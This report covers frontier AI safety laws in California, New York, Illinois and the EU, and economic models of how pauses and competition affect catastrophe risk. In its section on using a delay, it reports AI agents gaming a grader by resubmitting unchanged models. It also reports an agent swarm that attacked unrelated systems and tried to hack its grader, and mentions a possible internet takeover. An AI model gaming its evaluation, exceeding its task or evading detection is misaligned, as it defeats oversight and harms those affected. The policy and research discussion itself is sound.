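# How binding regulation of AI developers can affect frontier safety

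## What the law can require of AI developers, and how that could reduce risk

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Laws aimed at the most serious dangers of these models are recent. California's took effect in January 2026, and in August 2026 the European Union gained the power to fine developers under its own rules. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027.

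These laws focus on a few severe dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers misuse, where a model gives someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and loss of control, where a model evades its developer or user. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition almost word for word. The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it extends to harm to fundamental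 rights and to society as a whole.

Developers had made promises about these dangers before any state law bound them. A binding rule, unlike a promise, is a requirement that the state can enforce with penalties or orders. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks (written plans for testing models and for what to do when a risk threshold is reached), but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state can penalise a company that breaks its own. The state thus enforces a promise whose content the company largely chooses. The company can also change that content if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

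### From a rule to a lower risk

A rule makes people safer only if a legislature or regulator adopts it, the developer responds, the response changes how the company trains, tests or releases its models, and that change lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The last step can fail even when a company complies fully, because the rule may require something that has no bearing on risk.

There are two main routes along this chain. One, the delay pathway, slows the growth of capabilities. A rule might limit a developer's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train, study and run models), limit the share of compute that goes to capability research (work on making models more capable), or impose a waiting period. If the developer obeys and finds no way round the rule, each new level of capability arrives later, and safety researchers, who work on making models less likely to cause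 serious harm, have longer to prepare for it.

A limit on AI development helps safety research get further before a dangerous capability arrives only if it slows capabilities more than it slows safety research. Suppose a company would reach a dangerous capability in 18 months, and a limit delays this to 24 months. If safety research keeps its old pace, researchers get a third more done by then. But if the limit also slows safety research by a quarter, perhaps because safety researchers use the same chips, they get the same amount done in 24 months as they would have in 18.

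A law can impose duties on AI developers without changing the speed of development. It can require them to assess what a model could do, reduce the risk and report on both. These duties change development when a test reveals a danger that the company would otherwise have missed or tolerated, and the company then fixes, restricts or withholds the model. This requires tests good enough to find the danger and a company willing to act on a bad result.

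Reporting duties also have a slower effect, by informing later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench policies that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 should ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks for future policy. To the extent that the law works this way, though, it helps only once a government acts on the reports.

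One law can use both pathways. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) analyses SB 27, a California bill that would combine compute limits on AI research with minimum spending on safety and security. Even a law that only imposes safety duties delays releases somewhat, because the duties take time to carry out. People who want more regulation disagree about whether that delay is enough. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) ranks binding safety requirements as a high priority. Raemon, a commenter on the essay, replied that the next few AI systems will not be unsafe anyway, that "the thing we need is to slow down training and delay takeoff", and that safety requirements would slow development only slightly. The underlying question is whether the danger lies in models that a good test could catch before release or in later models that nobody is yet prepared for.

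### What the laws require

The American laws closely resemble one another. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. The changes aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, has the same core requirements and adds compulsory audits.

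The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and it imposes the heaviest duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a voluntary tool.

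| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
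| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds | Similar framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement in order to operate | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
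| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its infrastructure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
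| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers that choose to sign | Set criteria for acceptable risk; proceed only if a model meets them; report to the EU's AI Office | None of its own | Published 10 July 2025 |

None of these laws limits the speed of development. A company that carries out the assessments and files the reports may train the next model as fast as it can.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring developers to stop when risks are too high. Each signatory must divide every major risk into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory states which tiers it considers acceptable, adds a safety margin and justifies the choice. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it assesses the risks as acceptable.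 Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But signatories set their own limits, and a model within those limits faces no delay beyond the assessment.

American law has no equivalent. Moses observes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and the New York and Illinois texts set none either. California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it sets its risk thresholds, but doesn't specify what any threshold should be. The Illinois auditor must be financially independent of the developer, can see unredacted documents, and reports on material deviations. But the audit checks compliance only with the statute and the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass.

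The penalties differ by orders of magnitude. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that just crosses California's revenue threshold, and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may also request a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that fails to comply is liable to the same fines. The state laws do not give their regulators this power. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

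### How a developer may respond

For example, a rule could require developers to test how much every new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to publish the results. A company could respond in one or more of the following ways.

- It could comply in substance: run searching tests, and fix or withhold a model that does badly.
- It could comply in form, meeting the wording of the rule without reducing the risk, for instance by running only tests that it expects the model to pass.
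- It could comply and then offset part of the benefit elsewhere. A company that trusts its new safeguards may feel free to train more powerful models sooner.
- The risky work could move to a country or a company that the rule does not reach. This is leakage, and it can happen without anyone intending it, if customers or investors simply go to a developer outside the law.
- It could conceal a bad result, or arrange matters so that nobody writes one down.
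- It could lobby to change the rule, before or after the legislature passes it.

Existing laws guard against some of these responses better than others, and they address concealment the most. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. In Europe, signatories of the Code must give outside evaluators access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. Under the American definition of a critical safety incident, the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, counts only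 once it results in death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. A developer could therefore fail to tell the state about a serious theft without breaking any reporting rule.

How easily developers can escape a law depends on which models and companies it covers. New York's act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so moving an office would not be enough to avoid it. Staying under the revenue threshold is easier. A well-funded young company with a very capable model but few sales would be exempt from the framework duty in all three states. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation might then be needed. The EU's duties apply regardless of revenue, though small firms have simpler reporting.

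The laws contain nothing specific to prevent offset, in which a company improves its safeguards and then races ahead. This is unsurprising, since a legislature would have to regulate the racing itself to prevent it.

Lobbying has already shaped the rules. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers to test their most powerful models, submit to yearly audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. It passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's law also changed after passage, although Governor Kathy Hochul's stated complaint was that the bill lacked specificity.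 A study that looks only at how companies behave under a finished law will miss this lobbying, because it happens before the law takes effect.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

It is currently impossible to test directly whether such laws work by comparing the number of disasters among developers subject to them with the number among similar developers that are not.

The laws are too new to provide much evidence of their effects. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect. The EU's duties date from August 2025, but for the first twelve months the AI Office undertook to treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, so only the months since August 2026 show how companies behave when they can be fined. The first official summaries of incident reports are due from January 2027 in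 California, from 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois.

There are also very few companies to study. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number" of providers. The biggest of them sell in both California and Europe, so there is no comparable group outside the law. Comparing these companies with their own past doesn't help much either, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, and their models, their rivals and the available tests have all changed since. If a company tests more thoroughly in 2026 than it did in 2024, the reason may be the law, or it may be that the company's models are more dangerous.

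Even with better data, the rarity of catastrophes would make it hard to tell whether a law works. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of a year without one then rises only from 99 per cent to 99.5 per cent, so an observer would learn almost nothing from a single quiet year.

Researchers therefore have to study each step from regulation to risk separately, using whatever method suits it. They can use formal models to work out how competing companies would respond to a limit on development speed, given assumptions about what the companies want. They can also run experiments that put people in a simplified race or under a simulated audit and observe what they do. Developers' published documents and incident reports give some evidence of how real companies have responded so far, though mostly in the companies' own words. Older regulated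 industries have the long accident records that AI lacks, but they differ from AI, so their lessons may not apply. Estimates of the final step, how changes in development affect the risk of catastrophe, still rely heavily on projections and expert judgement.

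## Theory of delay: when extra time lowers risk

Even if a developer obeys a limit on its speed and finds no way around it, the chance of a catastrophe falls only if what safety researchers learn in the extra months reduces the risk by more than those months add. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026), models this trade-off mathematically. Most of the paper concerns competition between developers, but its initial model of a single developer is enough to show when delay helps.

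### A developer working alone

Gan follows the developer through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The developer spends half of its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety research, and the rest on serving customers.

The first equation gives the speed of capability growth:

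dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

t is time in months, and F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. Gan sets the exponent ε at one half, so the developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. φ(F) is the productivity of capability research once AI has reached level F. It rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. The developer therefore takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three to cover the second.

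Safety knowledge grows separately:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero, and s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. The yield σ(F) is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5 per cent share. Gan holds this yield constant at 0.086. The multiplier y(s) equals 1 at the usual share and rises with s. In this theory, knowledge does not go out of date, so what researchers learn from today's model still protects people from later ones.

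The third equation combines the other two into the hazard, λ, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The last factor is the protection that knowledge provides. Every additional 0.69 of S halves the hazard.

The term h(F) is *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of capability F in use. This danger builds up over time even if nobody trains anything new, because the model can cause harm in any month it is used. The term k(F) is the basis of *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, however fast the developer makes it. A pause in training stops step hazard completely but not state hazard. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

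Adding up λ over the period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe during the period is P = 1 − e^(−H).

### What a year of safety research is worth

Gan starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a judgement from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) is about 0.75. Half of this hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months.

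Suppose the developer instead stops capability research for the first 12 months, continues safety research at the usual rate, and then follows its original path a year late. The year adds 12 × 0.086, or 1.03, to the stock of knowledge. That multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), about 0.36, which reduces the hazard from 1.39 to about 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 per cent. The developer's existing model stays in use during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) puts the hazard from this at 0.018, which brings the chance to 40 per cent.

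This 40 per cent is an input to the theory. The AI Futures Project had judged that a strict regime of safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level) would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan assumed that a year's pause would achieve the same reduction and chose σ to match. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The example illustrates how delay can reduce risk, but it is not independent evidence that a year's pause would reduce it by this much.

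The equations are more useful for comparing ways the developer could use the pause. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for instance because staff learn from watching deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. If the developer gives all its compute to customers during the pause, learning runs at half its usual rate. If it moves the idle research compute into safety, learning runs at 2.16 times the usual rate. Putting these rates into the 12-month example gives a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. A law that imposed a pause without specifying how to use the freed compute could lead to either outcome.

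### Why slowing down buys less time than expected

In Gan's calibration, halving the compute for capability research lengthens the time to a dangerous capability from 18 months to only 22.1, rather than doubling it. This is partly because compute has diminishing returns. With half the compute, research still runs at 71 per cent of its former speed, which would lengthen 18 months to about 25 if total compute stood still. But total compute keeps growing, so a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later capability level.

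The table shows how this works for larger cuts, with safety research held at 5 per cent of compute. The probabilities come from Gan's paper, and the times follow from its formula.

| Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Extra time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 months | none | 75% |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 10.2 months | 52% |
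| 5% | 33.1 months | 15.1 months | 40% |

A rule that took away four fifths of the compute for capability research would thus buy about ten months.

An older objection to pausing AI, the "overhang" argument, rests on the same mechanism. While a developer waits, chips accumulate and researchers find better algorithms. When the pause ends, the developer can use both at once, and capability jumps. Society then gets less of the gradual warning that steady progress would have given.

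In Gan's model, the developer has four times as much compute after a 12-month pause. If it immediately resumes spending half of that on capability research, it finishes the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause postpones the end of that period by only about five months. Solving the hazard equation for this case gives a 52 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 40 per cent if the developer resumes at its old pace. The overhang therefore cancels about a third of the pause's benefit. The rest remains because the researchers keep what they learned.

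One reply is that the jump happens only if the limit disappears overnight. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that a developer starting a year late can follow its original path exactly with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. A regulator could end the pause and cap the research share at one eighth, which would leave the accumulated chips available for safety research. In the full version of this policy, which Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the developer puts all its compute into safety for a year, then repeats the original path and gives everything left over to safety. The calculated chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, even with safety research only 0.69 times as productive as in the main calibration. However, customers get no service from this compute for 30 months.

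Another reply is that compute might not keep growing at the same rate. Gan assumes that it does, whatever the developer decides, in these papers and in the companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). But companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them, and a lasting limit on capability research could lead them to buy fewer.

A government could also limit compute directly, but algorithms would still improve. A reader commenting on *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, assumed that compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic progress adds another factor of three. As a rough estimate, freezing the size of those runs would then postpone a danger five years away by about seven years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves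 about sixfold a year, which would shorten the delay to about four years. Both estimates leave out the effect of a freeze on algorithmic research, which needs compute for experiments.

### When waiting is useless or harmful

If safety researchers learn nothing during a delay, the delay increases risk. With S stuck at zero, the cumulative hazard consists only of state hazard, which grows with the time spent at each level of capability, and step hazard, which depends only on how far capability rises. Slowing down increases state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. In Gan's calibration without safety learning, slower research raises the risk at every research share.

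Waiting can also do harm when researchers are learning, if the danger comes from models already in use. In Gan's example, state hazard is the same at every level of capability and there is no step hazard. The next model is then no more dangerous than the present one, so an extra month of development only adds a month of exposure. This result depends on the theory's general assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI still under human control helps make its successors safe. If the danger continued afterwards, getting through takeoff sooner would not end the exposure.

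The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. At the start of the takeoff period, state hazard is about 0.002 a month, so waiting adds almost no risk. At the end of a full-speed period it is about 0.6 a month, which would mean a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe in one month of waiting. With safety research at its usual share, an extra month's wait in month 15 still removes more hazard than it adds, but by month 17 it adds about three times as much as it removes. A government that waits until the danger is obvious could therefore stop training at the worst moment. It would also have to take the dangerous models out of use, a power that American state regulators lack.

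The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues more generally that speeding up technology as a whole can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. This is because society passes through each dangerous stage more quickly, and because growth makes people richer and therefore willing to give up more consumption for safety. Gan credits Trammell and Aschenbrenner with separating the risk that accrues with time from the risk that accrues with progress.

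This is a good argument against slowing everything down, but it is weaker against a limit on capability research alone, which is meant to let protective technology get ahead. Whether delay helps depends on what makes safety knowledge grow. In Gan's calibration it grows with time, so each year at the usual safety share adds another 1.03 whether or not capability advances. If researchers could learn about dangerous systems only by building more capable ones, or if safety spending rose only with AI-driven wealth, a pause would add little to safety knowledge.

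The probabilities above leave out the benefits people forgo during a delay. The economist Charles Jones asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much existential risk a society should accept for the growth AI could bring. Someone who values that growth highly could reject a delay even if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

### What researchers could do with the time

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best-known recent case for using a delay well. Amodei argues that the pause some people called for in 2023 would have made little sense. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about alignment risks. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce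 the risk.

Researchers now have more to study, including behaviour they could only speculate about in 2023. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance.

In Gan's notation, Amodei's claim is that σ rises with F, meaning that a month of safety research yields more when the models are more advanced. But that alone cannot settle when to pause. The next model will always be more informative than the present one, so the same reasoning could justify postponing a pause indefinitely while state hazard climbs. The best moment would be when models already show the dangerous behaviour but are too weak to do lasting damage with it. Amodei warns that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which suggests that this window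 is short. Amodei also runs a company that a pause in 2023 might have stopped, so outsiders have reason to want evidence for both claims.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on what safety researchers could achieve, by testing whether AI agents can do part of the research themselves. It covers ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to fix it in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.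 The agents never saw the test questions, and a method was disqualified if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark not disclosed to the agents, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

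The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. But giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, so they do not seem to have needed direction on these problems.

In a further experiment, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, not far below the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

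These results make it more plausible that a developer could quickly use spare compute to improve safety, without first finding and training more researchers. They apply only to failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that unknown or rare failures give the agents no clear target to optimize. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. The researchers warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. Agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but an agent that tried harder to evade detection might succeed.

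Without a benchmark, someone has to judge which research is worth doing, and AI models are still poor at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had a model write safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed widely. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

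With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best result could be close to chance. The test may also understate what models can do. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent when the two proposals answered different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models could form a considered opinion, because people had only about ten minutes per proposal and models had little room to reason and no web search. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks at the time.

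Capability research has less of this problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, feedback is easier to get. If models stay weak at judging safety proposals, AI will probably speed up capability research more than the parts of safety research that are hard to score. People will have to do much of that safety work at human speed, and limiting capability research would give them more time.

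## Theory of competition: how rivals respond to a limit on speed

A developer with no competitors would slow down voluntarily if it judged the extra safety knowledge to be worth the wait. When developers compete, each has less reason to wait than the industry as a whole, because the company that slows bears the full commercial cost of its delay while its rivals and everyone else share the benefit of lower risk.

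### Why each developer goes faster than all would choose together

Gan adds two rivals to the single developer described above. Each of the three chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and keeps to that share throughout the takeoff period. Each tries to make this payoff as large as possible:

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

H is now the average of the three developers' cumulative hazards, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe at any one developer reduces all three developers' payoffs to zero. T is the month in which the developer completes the takeoff period, and r is the discount rate, which reduces a payoff by 0.25 per cent for each month of waiting. B is the value of a developer that completes the period safely, Π is the extra value of leading the market, and p is the developer's chance of becoming the leader.

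A developer's chance of beating a rival depends on their relative timing. A one-year head start multiplies the developer's odds by 2.5, but the odds don't change if every developer arrives a year earlier.

To find out when a developer would accept a delay, Gan uses the "value of a month", V, the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month removes. At full speed V is 8.3 per cent, meaning that a month takes 0.083 off a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The developer weighs this against what the month costs:

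1. If one of the three developers arrives a month later, only its own models become less dangerous, so the industry's hazard falls by a third of V.
2. The month costs the developer 0.25 per cent through discounting. It also worsens the developer's odds of winning the market, which costs another 2.5 per cent if the prize makes up half of the industry's value.
3. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if a third of V is at least 2.75 per cent, which means that V must be at least about 8.3 per cent.

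For N developers, the condition is V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 a month here) and π is the prize as a share of the industry's value.

Suppose that a common rule, which sets a single limit for every competing developer, delays all three by a month. Hazard falls by the full V, and no developer falls behind a rival. The only loss is from discounting, so the delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25 per cent. For a racing developer, the minimum V that justifies a delay is 33 times as high.

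| Case | Hazard reduction needed to justify one more month | Compute share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard that its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
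| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | not applicable | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other. Because a racing developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, its private reasons for speed weigh three times as heavily against that danger. Neither distortion alone would make developers spend close to half their compute on capability research.

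The 12-month case is the most relevant to legislation, since few legislatures would consider a delay of more than four years. It achieves about 40 per cent of the unrestricted common rule's risk reduction. The year-long pause described above does better, at 40 per cent, because all the extra learning happens before the dangerous stages.

### What drives the numbers

These are scenario calculations, not forecasts. They use the same 18 months and 75 per cent as before, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. The theory therefore assumes that companies race this hard, and shows how much a head start must be worth to them if they do.

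The 69-month figure depends on some generous assumptions. The common rule maximizes the developers' own joint payoff, which excludes their earnings from customers in the meantime and the benefits the public forgoes. Compute is also assumed to keep growing at its usual rate, and slower growth would make the delay longer. At the usual rate, each developer would own about 2,900 times as much compute by month 69 as at the start, so even 0.06 per cent of it would exceed the developer's entire original stock.

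Gan's results also depend on the value of winning. If a head start improved a developer's odds half as much, racers would devote only 8 per cent of compute to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If a head start improved the odds twice as much, racers would devote 95 per cent, all the compute not reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 per cent.

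The results also depend on the danger at full speed. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the main case. The racing hurdle is then about seven times the common one. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ leads racing developers to choose half of compute. Developers race even harder in a short takeoff, because each extra month at a dangerous level adds more exposure.

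### When only one developer slows

If one of the three developers adopts the 0.06 per cent share while the others remain free to choose, Gan calculates that the rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when the limit binds all three. Most of this fall comes from removing one company's contribution to the danger, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if the rivals had not slowed at all.

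A milder limit adopted by only one developer does no better relative to the same limit applied to all developers. If one developer holds itself to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, whereas a 10 per cent limit on all developers would reduce it to 52 per cent.

Whether rivals slow down when one developer does depends on how much leading the market is worth. The rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. With three developers, a slight slowdown by one makes the others slow only if leading the market is worth more than three times as much as simply surviving. If it is worth less, they speed up.

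Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about unilateral action in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one company credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Their conclusion probably differs from Gan's partly because the competitors in their model can move resources from speed into safety, whereas Gan holds safety spending fixed.

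Gan's theory depends heavily on the commitment to a common limit being credible. In the theory, a voluntary pledge to follow the limit would collapse, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again. A law could make the commitment credible.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, which may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. The same companies might also welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, so their support is weak evidence that a particular rule would work.

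### When a law requires safety but leaves speed free

A safety requirement can encourage racing. Suppose a law makes every developer spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety research, five times the usual share. Safety knowledge then accumulates about 1.6 times as fast, so an extra month of delay reduces the hazard by less. Racing developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to only 53.6 per cent.

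If the companies had stayed at 50 per cent, the chance would be about 46 per cent by Gan's equations. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Every company obeys the law, so none of this offset comes from violations.

The example probably exaggerates how far developers would go. They put a quarter of their compute into safety and three quarters into capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. In Gan's theory this loses a company nothing, but a real company needs the revenue. Even a less extreme response would offset part of the safety gain. If better methods raise the productivity of safety research by a quarter, racing developers increase capability research to 61 per cent of compute, and the risk falls to 66 per cent. It would have fallen to 63 per cent if their speed had not changed.

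Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies accept safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company gains as much as before from moving faster. In the model, the accord can lower risk through more or better safety work, but it cannot slow the race. By the same reasoning, writing these controls into law would make them binding but wouldn't slow the race either.

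The conclusion also applies to any law that requires safety audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. However, Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, or what happens if one finds a fault and the company withholds the model. Audits that regularly led companies to withhold models would slow development, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

### Whether rivals could slow down without a law

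The developers in Gan's theory each choose a fixed research share, so none can respond when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows two companies to change speed at any moment, which makes voluntary restraint possible.

In the model, safety advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no risk of disaster while the most capable AI system stays at or below the safety level. Once it rises above that level, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. The companies can race, or they can practise pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, in this case to keep them level with safety.

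Whether the companies race or pace depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing. If both race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, both do better by racing, and no threat can sustain pacing. When the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, perpetual racing cannot last, because a company in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two values, either racing or pacing can last. A company will pace if it expects its rival to pace too and to resume racing after any breach.

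For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.

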